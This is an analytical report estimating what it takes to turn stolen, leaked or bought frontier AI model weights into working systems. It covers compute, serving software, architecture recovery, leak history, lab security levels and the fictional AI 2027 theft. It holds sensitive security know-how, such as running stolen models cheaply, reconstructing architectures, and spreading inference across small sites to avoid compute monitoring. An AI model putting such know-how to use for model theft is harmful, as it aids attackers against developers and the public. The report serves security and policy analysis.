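# From stolen or purchased AI models to working systems: what else is needed, and how it is estimated

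## What does a thief or buyer get, and what is still missing?

An advanced AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers. To have a working system, someone who steals the file, buys it or finds a leaked copy still needs chips to run the model, software that runs it properly, and people who know what to ask it and what to do with the answers. The *integration barrier* is the compute (computing power), engineering, tools, skills and time needed to get useful results from a capability after obtaining it. This is a working definition, since the field has no settled term.

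How much else a thief needs to get a stolen model working affects what the theft is worth, and so how much a developer should spend on security. A thief who needs little else gains, within days, the use of a model that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to make. But if much more is needed, a small group may have no use for the same file for months, and by then a free model may do the same work.

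### The parts of a working system

*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, interviewed 32 experts for a 2024 report on protecting weights. They write that everything expensive about making a model ends up in the weights, including the compute, the training data and the improvements in method, so someone who has a copy doesn't have to pay for these again. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, they cite an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing and a reported training cost of $78 million. A GPU is the type of chip on which most developers train their models. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Both models are old by now, and in December 2026 the Greek news site Newsit wrote of billions of dollars of investment behind the strongest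 current models.

*Architecture* is the structure of the calculations that use the weights. Without it, the weights are a very long list of numbers with nothing to show which number multiplies what. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. It is far less information, little enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers trying to make the model run faster. RAND also thinks that a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

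*Inference* means running a trained model to produce outputs. The *serving stack* is the software that loads the weights onto chips and runs inference correctly and fast for many requests. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can take up terabytes, more than any single chip's memory holds, so the serving stack has to split the model across several chips and coordinate them. Developers write much of this software specifically for their own models and machines. There is also free serving software, which people use to run *open-weight models* (models whose weights the developer has published).

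A thief needs enough *chips* to hold the model before it can answer a single question, and many more to answer thousands of questions at once. The thief can own or rent them.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out long tasks. If a programmer pastes faulty code into a model without a harness, the model can suggest a correction, but the programmer has to test it. Inside a harness, the same model can open the files, run the program, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary.

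*Post-training* is further training after the main run that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. Its results are already in the weights of a finished product, so a thief who takes the final version doesn't need to repeat it. A model stolen before post-training is finished may be knowledgeable but awkward to use. The new owner also needs more post-training to make the model do something the developer never prepared it for.

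Some of what a customer experiences as "the model" is not in the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 ships with a wider set of filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally and offers Mythos 5 by invitation. Someone who had only the weights would have neither set of filters, and Anthropic's staff would not be monitoring their use. A thief would not want these safeguards, so their absence would not make the stolen model less useful to them.

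The last requirement is *operators*, the people who set the tasks, judge the outputs and act on them. They bring *tacit knowledge*, among other things, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The corresponding property of an organisation is *absorptive capacity*, its ability to recognise, take in and apply knowledge from outside. People disagree about how much of this a good model can supply. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, claims that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hacking operations and individuals. This claim is only about operators. The people in those cases used models that Anthropic ran on its own chips and serving stack, so their success doesn't show how they would have fared with a stolen file.

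### Two quantities, and a third that people confuse with them

The integration barrier is better measured as two quantities than as one. The first is the cost and time to reach a *first useful output*, when someone has the model running and has obtained one result they can use. The second is the cost and time to reach *use at scale*, when the model works steadily on many tasks at once, with the speed and reliability that the intended use requires.

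A first useful output and use at scale can be far apart because they require different things. A first useful output requires a sufficient machine for a short time and someone who can make the software work. Use at scale requires chips and electricity in proportion to the work, a harness suited to the task, and staff to check the results. A group that wants a single piece of advice can stop after the first useful output. A government that wants thousands of copies of the model searching for software flaws, or a company that wants to sell a rival product, also needs the resources for scale. Two analysts may therefore agree on the facts even if one calls the barrier "low" with the small group in mind and the other calls it "high" with the government in mind.

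Neither quantity measures the actor's *usable uplift*, which is what it can do with the acquired capability beyond what it could do with openly available tools. A stolen model can run well and still provide almost no uplift. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the opinion that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, is already as capable as Mythos 5. It offers no measurement for this, and the opinion may well be wrong. But if it were right, a thief could steal Mythos 5, get it running in an afternoon and gain almost nothing, because an equally capable model was already available to download.

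### What each acquisition leaves missing

People steal, leak or buy more than model weights. Some get hold of an account, and others collect a model's outputs for *distillation*, which is training another model on those outputs. Others obtain *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build and improve models. The table sets out the main cases, assuming the actor starts with nothing else.

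| What the actor acquires | What this provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The trained capability, with whatever post-training that copy has had | Architecture, serving stack, chips, harness, operators |
| Weights with code | The capability, the architecture and perhaps the developer's own serving stack | Chips of the kind the code expects, or engineers to adapt it; often a harness; operators |
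| A harness | Tools, memory and instructions for long tasks | A model strong enough to use them, a way to run it, operators |
| Account access | A complete system that the developer runs | Control: the developer filters requests, can watch use and can close the account; operators |
| Model outputs | Examples from which another model can learn | A model to train, chips to train it on, and every part needed to run the result |
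| Algorithmic insights | Knowledge of how to build or improve a model | Training data, compute on the scale of a training run, staff able to apply the ideas, and all the parts after that |
| Chips | Compute | A model, a serving stack, electricity and a building to house them, operators |
| Chip designs | A description of a chip | A factory that can make it, manufacturing skill, software for the finished chip, and then everything in the row above |

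Few real actors start with nothing, though, so how much of the right-hand column they still need depends on who they are. A rival AI company runs models of its own, so it already has chips, a serving stack, harnesses and engineers, and may need very little of what the top row lists as missing. A criminal group with the same file would have to rent, hire or learn nearly all of it.

A buyer may also get more than a thief, because a legitimate seller can supply documentation, updates and people who answer questions and share some of their tacit knowledge. Someone who buys a stolen copy gets only the file and whatever the thief understood about it.

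### Two meanings of "software or hardware"

People often ask whether the barrier is lower for software than for hardware, and the question has two meanings.

What is still missing can depend on *what the actor acquired*. Weights, code and outputs are software, and copying them costs almost nothing. Chips are physical objects that someone has to ship and install. A chip design is a set of files that a spy can copy as easily as any other, but it is useless until a factory turns it into a chip.

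What is still missing can also depend on where the result must take effect. A model that looks for flaws in computer programs does all its work on computers, and its operators can test each result at once. A model that helps run a chemistry laboratory or steer a drone also needs equipment, materials and people to do physical work, and mistakes take longer to find.

The meanings are independent. Stolen weights (software) can be used for a physical task, and smuggled chips (hardware) can run a model that only writes code. A statement such as "software is easy to absorb" may therefore be true of copying a model but false of the job its new owner has in mind.

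### The record of leaks and thefts

In 2024 RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and "arguably" a second. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND probably wrote "arguably" because the press described the Mistral model as nearing GPT-4's performance, not matching it. Such leaks are irreversible because the developer cannot retrieve copies of the weights once they are on strangers' computers.

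In both cases, someone who had permission to hold the weights leaked them. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and a copy then appeared online for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive attributed the leak there to an employee of a customer with early access. So leaks of leading models are on record, even though there is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder or a spy taking a frontier model's weights from a developer's own systems.

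Other incidents have come close, and most belong in other rows of the table. The clearest involved access to models. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not generally available at the time. They could use that model for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and reported that they had not reached any weights or customer data. The Week's *AI arms race* describes what appears to be the same episode at an earlier stage, when Anthropic had confirmed only that it was investigating "unauthorised access" through a supplier. Because Anthropic was running the model for them, the contractors had a better system than any thief of weights would have on the first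 day, but they kept only what they had saved once the key stopped working.

A loss of insights is harder to see. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models inside AI companies, says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Staff discussions there would probably include algorithmic insights but not weights. TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025 describes a case that is even harder to classify. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security, had learned from officials and data-centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre. They did not name the company or say what was stolen. It could have been weights, but it could equally have been code or building plans, so this second-hand account cannot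 count as a confirmed theft of a model.

*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Access to a company's network does not by itself give access to its model weights, which developers usually keep behind further controls, but the break-in suggests that the outer defenses are not very strong.

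The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company that found out might not disclose the theft.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report also set out five security levels for model weights, which have become the usual yardstick. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers who work for governments.

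On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the *Financial Times* they were "not even fully" at level 3. The rating describes how well the companies could resist a theft and does not show that one has occurred, as Newmoney, a Greek business site, warns.

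Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact number, since an outsider cannot easily tell a company slightly below level 3 from one slightly above it. But it does little to weaken the main point, which Anthropic had already conceded. In its risk report of August 2026, the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its protections. It added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. A company gains nothing by inventing such a weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating. OpenAI replied in Newsit that it has many layers of protection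 and uses AI in some of them, which does not settle the matter.

Known measures that would raise the security level include cutting critical machines off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees near sensitive material. Newmoney reports that these measures are expensive and can slow the development of new models at a time when the companies are racing each other. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions ten controls already in place at the company, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a multi-terabyte file unnoticed. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten.

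Anthropic expects the task to get harder, for reasons that also apply to its competitors. New data centres use different suppliers, some of which are worse at security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. As developers check their customers more closely and make distillation harder, it becomes more expensive to get a model's abilities without stealing it, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. This last argument assumes that a thief could use the weights.

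### Two views of the prize

One view is that a thief who has the weights has nearly everything of value, because the weights contain the result of all the costly work and anything else the thief needs is cheap or easy to get. RAND lists only the architecture and the compute for inference as remaining needs.

The opposing view is that running and applying a model is now the larger cost. The most valuable uses are long tasks, which need a lot of compute, a harness suited to the model, and people who can tell good results from bad ones, none of which come with the model file.

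## How much computing power does it take to run a stolen frontier model?

Nevo and colleagues at RAND thought that someone who stole a model's weights would still need two things: its architecture and the computing power for inference. The computing power looked cheap. In 2024 they estimated that it would cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. A token is a piece of a word, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words on average.

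Nevo put it more strongly in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), calling the compute for inference "negligible". He said a thief might also need the exact architecture and some understanding of machine learning, but that these were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

A customer pays roughly half a cent to a company that already has thousands of chips and keeps them busy with other customers' requests. A thief has to get the chips first, and may have only one user to keep them busy. The compute may still be negligible, depending on the size of the model and how much work the thief wants from it.

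### Fitting the model into memory

A chip can use weights quickly only if they are in its own fast memory. The memory needed is

*memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + simultaneous requests × working memory per request*

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Engineers can store each one in two bytes, one byte or half a byte. Each step down halves the file size but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which can make the model less accurate.

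Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed frontier models, so the example here has to be an open-weight model. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral published its weights in late October 2026, as reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

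The weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters fill 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip that was standard in 2024 and 2025, has 141 GB of memory (Dean 2025, *Compute Forecast*). A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, so the model fits on one server with 128 GB to spare, or 78 GB if "1 trillion" is rounded down from 1.05 trillion. The model needs two servers at two bytes per parameter and four chips at half a byte.

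The model needs the spare room for its working memory, called the KV cache. This holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so far in a request, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Longer text takes more memory.

Dean considers a hypothetical 2027 model with 10 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 5 TB (5,000 GB). He puts them on a future inference chip with 17.8 TB of memory and reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for working memory. He calculates that a request with 20,000 tokens of text needs 25 GB of working memory, so the chip can handle 440 requests at once. Further requests would have to wait or use slower memory.

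A smaller model such as Large 4 should need much less working memory per request. But Mistral lists a maximum of a million tokens for it, and a request that long could take about 50 times as much working memory as one of 20,000 tokens. Running a stolen model on all of a company's code may therefore require a second server, even though the weights fit on one.

### Why one user needs almost as many chips as hundreds

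The amount of calculation is easier to estimate than the memory. For each token, a model does about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter. Many large models, including Large 4, are mixtures of experts. They contain many smaller networks, the "experts", and send each token to only a few of them, so only some parameters are active for any one token. Franzen gives 49 billion active parameters for Large 4, so each token takes about 98 billion operations.

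That is a small number for modern chips. Dean puts the H200's speed at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so eight of them could in principle do the calculations for 80,000 tokens per second. A single user gets far fewer, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips must read all the active weights from memory for each one. At one byte per parameter, that is 49 GB per token. Eight H200s can together read 38,400 GB per second, which limits a single user to about 780 tokens per second, and in practice far fewer because the chips also have to exchange results. The user therefore pays for the whole server while using less than 1% of its computing capacity.

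The remedy is *batching*, in which the server works on many requests at the same time and uses each weight for several of them once it has read it. Suppose 500 people send requests to the same server. Between them they will need nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read all 1,000 GB at every step, and they can do this about 38 times per second. Each user then gets at most 38 tokens per second, but the server produces 19,000, about 24 times as many as for the single user. (This leaves out working memory, which would lower both figures and might not leave room for 500 requests.)

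Operators therefore have to trade speed for each user against total output. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which accompany a public benchmark of AI chips, describe the same trade-off and note that total output per chip largely determines the cost per token. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model over more servers also helps, provided there are enough requests to keep them all busy. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) reports that each server's output rises as more servers share the work.

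A thief with few requests gets none of these savings. At $2 per chip per hour, a rental price DeepSeek has used in its own accounts, a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour. If a single user gets 50 tokens per second from it, a million tokens cost about $89, 18 times the maximum RAND gave. But running the server all day costs only $384. For someone who wants a few valuable answers, the price per token hardly matters, and Nevo's "negligible" is about right.

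### What a real service achieves

These calculations give upper limits that a working service doesn't reach. The best public figures on actual performance come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which published statistics for 24 hours of its service in February 2025. Its models are also mixtures of experts, and are somewhat smaller than Large 4.

The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion that day. The company used an average of 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, or about 1,800 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, this cost $87,072, or $0.52 per million tokens written, including the cost of reading. That is about a tenth of RAND's maximum.

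The figures are consistent. A server could read about 73,700 tokens per second or write about 14,800. At those speeds, reading 608 billion tokens in a day takes about 95 servers and writing 168 billion takes about 131, for a total of 226. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, an Atlas Cloud article that reproduces DeepSeek's statistics, adds that each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At that rate, the service was writing about 93,000 answers at any one moment, or roughly 50 per chip.

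Two of DeepSeek's savings would be hard for a thief to copy. The company could reuse saved results from earlier requests for 56% of its input tokens, which is easier when many requests begin with the same text. It also moved servers to research and training at night, when demand fell. A thief who owns chips and has no other use for them pays for the idle hours too.

Outsiders can get close to this efficiency. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how a team ran DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100 chips with free software and nearly matched the company's reported output. The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens. This seems to leave out the server time spent processing input, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.52. Renting 96 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $4,600 a day, which a medium-sized company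 or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

The price customers pay is a poor guide to what a thief would pay, because someone who runs a stolen copy efficiently doesn't pay the developer's margin. If DeepSeek had charged its full R1 price for every token that day, it would have earned $562,027, more than six times the rental cost of the chips.

### From one user to thirty thousand agents

An *agent* is a copy of a model that works through a long task in a harness. DeepSeek's ratio of 50 simultaneous answers per chip gives a rough estimate of how many chips a group of agents needs. The middle column of the table applies this ratio to a model like Large 4. The right-hand column is for the 10-trillion-parameter model in Dean's forecast, which uses all its parameters for every token and so needs about 200 times as much calculation per token. All costs assume $2 per chip per hour and one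 byte per parameter.

| Use | Model like Mistral Large 4 | Hypothetical model with 10 trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 8 chips, about $400 a day | 72 chips, about $3,500 a day |
| 1,000 agents | 24 chips, about $1,200 a day | about 3,900 chips, $190,000 a day |
| 30,000 agents | about 590 chips, $28,000 a day | about 118,000 chips, $5.6 million a day |

The number of chips needed depends on memory for one user but on the amount of calculation for thousands of agents, which is why the gap between the two columns grows from a factor of 9 to a factor of about 200.

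The true figures could be several times higher or lower. DeepSeek's average answer drew on only 4,989 tokens, whereas an agent that has worked for hours may have ten times as much in its working memory, so fewer agents fit on a chip. But agents often stop writing while they wait for a program to finish. The table also assumes Nvidia chips and software tuned for them, and a model can run slowly at first on other chips. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's V4 model ran badly on AMD chips at launch, and that AMD's engineers then made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days.

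Mistral's prices are a check on the middle column. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens written and $0.70 per million read, or $0.07 if it can reuse saved results. If 30,000 agents read and wrote in the same proportions as DeepSeek's users, Mistral would charge about $180,000 a day, over six times the estimate in the table. Part of the difference must be Mistral's margin, and part may be that Large 4 is more expensive to run than DeepSeek's older models. A thief's cost for a model of this size probably lies between the table's estimate and Mistral's price.

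The right-hand column is less certain, because nobody outside the companies knows how many parameters the best closed models use per token. Dean guesses 10 trillion for early 2027 and expects the figure to fall to 2 trillion by the end of that year as developers make their models more efficient. He also estimates that OpenAI needed about 75,000 H100s in 2024 to process 2 trillion tokens a day. That is 16 times as many chips per token as DeepSeek used, so DeepSeek's figures may well understate how many chips a stolen frontier model would need.

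Even so, the amounts for one user are small in both columns. Buying eight H200s instead of renting them would cost about $320,000, using Dean's figure of $40,000 per chip for the cost of ownership. Buying 590 would cost about $24 million, and they would draw roughly 0.6 megawatts. Only the last cell of the table, with 118,000 chips drawing about 118 megawatts, requires a large data centre that few organisations other than governments and big technology companies could supply.

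### Does heavier use of inference make stolen weights less valuable?

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. Then OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering and gives better answers the longer it reasons. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considered what would happen if developers put most of their additional compute into this kind of reasoning.

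Ord, a researcher at Oxford, bases his argument about theft on a scenario in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the inference compute used for each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief still saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and that saving shrinks by a factor of about four each year as better methods and cheaper chips make an equally good model cheaper to train. But the thief has to pay for the hundredfold increase in inference. If they want to use the model at the scale leading companies do, inference will be most of their total cost and far more than they saved on training.

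Ord uses the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold (10<sup>0.7</sup>) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10<sup>27</sup>. Most of such a model's ability comes from running it on chips that the thief doesn't have.

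DeepSeek's figures give a way to test this. Dividing the training cost that a thief avoids by the daily cost of inference gives the number of days until inference has cost more than training would have. At $87,072 a day, DeepSeek's whole service would take about two and a half years to spend the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. If every answer needed 100 times as much inference, it would take nine days. (The two figures come from different companies and models, so only the orders of magnitude mean anything.)

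So Ord's conclusion follows easily from his assumptions for a thief who wants to run a public service, but not for a small user. Someone who rents one server for $384 a day would take over 500 years to spend $78 million, and even someone who rents 100 would take more than five years.

The assumption that training stays at GPT-4's scale now looks doubtful. Ord himself was unsure whether growth in scale had stopped or only slowed. Newsit reports billions of dollars of investment behind the strongest current models, which suggests that a thief now avoids a much larger cost than in 2023. The cost of running a large model can still reach the cost of training it. Running 30,000 agents, at the table's total of $5.6 million a day, would cost a billion dollars in about six months.

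Ord describes a second possibility, in which developers use the additional inference during training. They let a model reason at length, keep its best results and train a new model to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by repeatedly searching through thousands of possible moves to find good ones and then learning to predict what the search would find. Ord calls the consequences for governance more ambiguous in this case. The consequences for theft seem fairly clear, because the developer has already done much of the reasoning and stored the benefit in the weights, so a thief who takes the weights gets that benefit too.

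Developers currently run their models both to produce training data and to serve customers. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 20% of its compute to produce the data and about a third to serve customers.

### Lower prices and a few valuable tasks

One reply to Ord is that inference gets cheaper. RAND's 2024 estimate was at most half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. DeepSeek's average cost in February 2025 was $0.52 per million, and in late 2026 Mistral charged $2.10, including its margin, for a newer and probably much better model. These figures cover different models and mix costs with prices, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of decline. They suggest that RAND's maximum still holds for models of this size.

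How much the decline helps a thief depends on its speed. If inference became cheaper by a factor of four each year, the rate that Ord cites for training, the decline would cancel out a hundredfold increase in use in a little over three years. If only the chips improved, by the factor of 1.4 a year that Dean expects, it would take nearly 14 years. A thief with a fixed copy of the weights benefits automatically from cheaper chips and better serving software, but not from more efficient new models. Waiting also puts the thief further behind, because everyone else's models improve in the meantime.

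A thief may not need to run the model at scale. Ord makes this point when he discusses laws that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. He says someone could use 100,000 times the normal inference compute on a few important tasks and get the performance of a much stronger model.

Even a task that uses 100,000 times as many tokens as a normal answer would be cheap. If a normal answer is 1,000 tokens long, the task would use 100 million tokens, which would cost $52 at DeepSeek's rate and $500 at RAND's maximum. For the hypothetical model with 10 trillion active parameters, at 200 times DeepSeek's rate, it would cost about $10,000. A criminal group could afford dozens of such tasks, and a government thousands.

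Speed and research skill are limits as well as money. At 21 tokens per second, a single agent would take 55 days to write 100 million tokens, so finishing sooner requires work that many agents can share. Ord adds that many methods for using more inference stop helping beyond some point, and that getting past it takes skilled researchers. He also notes that developers were raising this point quickly, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model still improving with 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model used.

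According to Ord, additional inference helps most with tasks that take people a long time and whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as problems in mathematics and programming. The search for software flaws, one of the uses of a stolen model that governments fear most, fits this description well. Many agents can look in different places, and a test shows whether a flaw is real.

Nevo raised this kind of worry in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He was asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the developer releases a better model, and he agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries. But if a model can help someone do something terrible, he said, it doesn't become harmless because a better one exists a few months later. Ord and Nevo disagree less than it seems, because Ord is considering a thief who wants to replace a company's whole service,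 while Nevo is considering one who needs the model to succeed at one thing.

Inference is also less noticeable than training. A large training run works best with all its chips in one place, but a thief can spread inference over many smaller sites. For example, the 590 chips in the table could be split among ten ordinary buildings. Ord mentions that spreading inference out is a problem for governments that hope to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres.

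### A thief with a tenth of the world's compute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might develop, based on forecasts. Its thief has a great deal of compute and a use for all of it. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain. The weights go to DeepCent, an invented Chinese company that leads a national AI effort and wants the model to speed up its own AI research.

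China starts with about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. By the middle of 2026, DeepCent's group uses almost half of this compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean expects the world to have the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips by the end of 2026, which would put China's share at nearly 5 million.

China's compute is more than enough to run the stolen model. For early 2027, Dean assumes that the leading company uses 6% of its compute, the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, to run about 300,000 copies of a model as AI researchers. China could run the same number with about 8% of its compute.

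By August 2027, DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained the stolen model, but its research still moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". By then China has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent mostly lacks the compute its AI researchers need for their work, which stealing a model doesn't provide. Dean expects the leading company to spend 28% of its compute on experiments in the third quarter of 2027 and another 22% on producing training data.

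The theft still helps China a lot in the scenario. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, puts China about six months behind before it steals the weights and two months behind in August. The two-month gap understates China's disadvantage, because by then OpenBrain's AI makes research 25 times faster and DeepCent's only 10 times. A shortage of chips would matter less to a country with aims other than AI research. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and a government that used thousands of copies to break into foreign networks wouldn't need chips for large experiments.

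Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the world's stock has reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close, at 18 million and a share of about 9% for the leading company, though that share was if anything too low. The 6% for running copies is less well supported, because it comes from a part of the forecast that Dean labels a best guess.

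*AI 2027* is vaguer about how long it takes to put the stolen weights to use. In February, DeepCent "scrambles" to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By August it has done so, on a mixture of chips that are harder to work with than OpenBrain's, but the scenario doesn't describe the months in between.

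## How much engineering does it take to make stolen weights run correctly?

The work DeepCent's engineers would do in those months depends mostly on what else the spies took. If the spies also took the developer's code, the engineers would adapt working software to different chips. If they took only the weights, the engineers would first have to work out which calculations the weights are used in.

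### What a weight file reveals

*How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether thieves could rebuild an unreleased frontier model from its weights if its design were completely secret. One reply explained that the file would at least contain a list of tensors (blocks of numbers) with their sizes, and probably a useful name for each. Some files also describe parts of the architecture. An engineer can learn a lot about the model's design from this information.

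But the file may not show what the model does with the numbers. Each layer applies a simple formula, called the activation function, to its results, and the file may not record which one. A mixture-of-experts model also has a rule for choosing experts, and every language model needs a table for turning text into tokens, which developers often store in a separate file. The reply suggested that a standard activation function would be quick to identify, but that a frontier model has too many tensors for anyone to work out the whole design by trial and error.

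Another commenter guessed that the work could take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the developer had put into the architecture, because most of the time would go into reinventing them. These are forum users' guesses with no calculation behind them, and the range is too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

The upper figure is hard to believe. AI companies have invented their architectures with at most a few thousand researchers over several years, which is thousands of person-years, not millions. The thief's task is harder in one respect, because the thief must find the one design that fits the stolen weights, while the developer could choose any design that worked well. But the thief can test each guess on the weights and can start from the published research that most developers build on. The lower figure would be affordable.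 If "many" means 30 person-months and an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the work would cost $750,000, about 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

The same commenter gave one real example. Google published the weights of its Gemma models, a paper explaining how the models work, and a program to run them. The program had errors, and getting Gemma to work properly still took what the commenter called a "decently sized effort".

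The commenter also thought the whole scenario unrealistic, because thieves who could reach the weights could probably take important parts of the code too. Another reply agreed and added that working out the architecture from there "isn't too hard". This seems right for someone who breaks into the servers that run a model, since those servers also need the code, but it is less certain for someone who finds a stray backup of the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, which also helps the thief, who may only need to hire one former employee to learn it.

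Some evidence suggests that raw data alone is enough to reconstruct a model with a conventional design. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe earlier research in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the data passing between a server's processor and its AI chips, without the serving software's records of where each tensor was. Serving software normally stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a fixed order, so an observer can infer the layers and their sizes from the pattern. Someone who has only a file can't see the order in which a running model uses it, but usually has the names of the tensors.

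### How quickly volunteers ran LLaMA

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best-documented case of outsiders getting leaked weights to run. Meta had already published the code, so it shows how long the work takes when the architecture is known.

Someone leaked LLaMA's weights on 2 March 2023. On 10 March, a developer named Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an Apple laptop. *You can now run a GPT-3-level AI model on your laptop* (Edwards, 2023) reports that by 13 March people had also run LLaMA on Windows, on a Raspberry Pi (a tiny, cheap computer) and on a Pixel 6 phone.

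Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running the smallest version of LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on his laptop the night llama.cpp came out, and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Most of the instructions he needed came with the program. Gerganov had made the models small enough for a laptop by storing each parameter in half a byte, which reduced the smaller file to 4 GB and the larger to just under 8 GB.

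Eight days overestimates the time needed to get a first output. LLaMA's smaller versions already ran on a single powerful graphics card, so people who owned one could presumably use Meta's code as soon as they had the weights. Gerganov spent his eight days making the model run on much weaker machines.

Getting a stolen frontier model to run could take far longer than eight days, though. Mistral Large 4 has about 140 times as many parameters as the LLaMA that Willison ran first, and needs several chips working together. The volunteers also had Meta's paper and code, and could share their results openly. Replicate (2023), a company that hosts AI models, listed many LLaMA projects from a single week. A thief who wants to keep the theft secret can't ask the public for help.

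The model also ran slowly on the smaller devices. The Raspberry Pi needed about 10 seconds per token, so a 750-word answer would have taken nearly three hours, and the phone would have taken about seven hours. Edwards found the speed on a MacBook Air reasonable and the answers impressive for such a machine, but not as good as ChatGPT's. Some of that gap may have come from the compression, and some from the fact that Meta had not trained LLaMA to be a chat assistant.

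### Running as well as at the developer

Open-weight models let anyone measure this second gap by comparing the answers that the developer and other companies get from the same weights.

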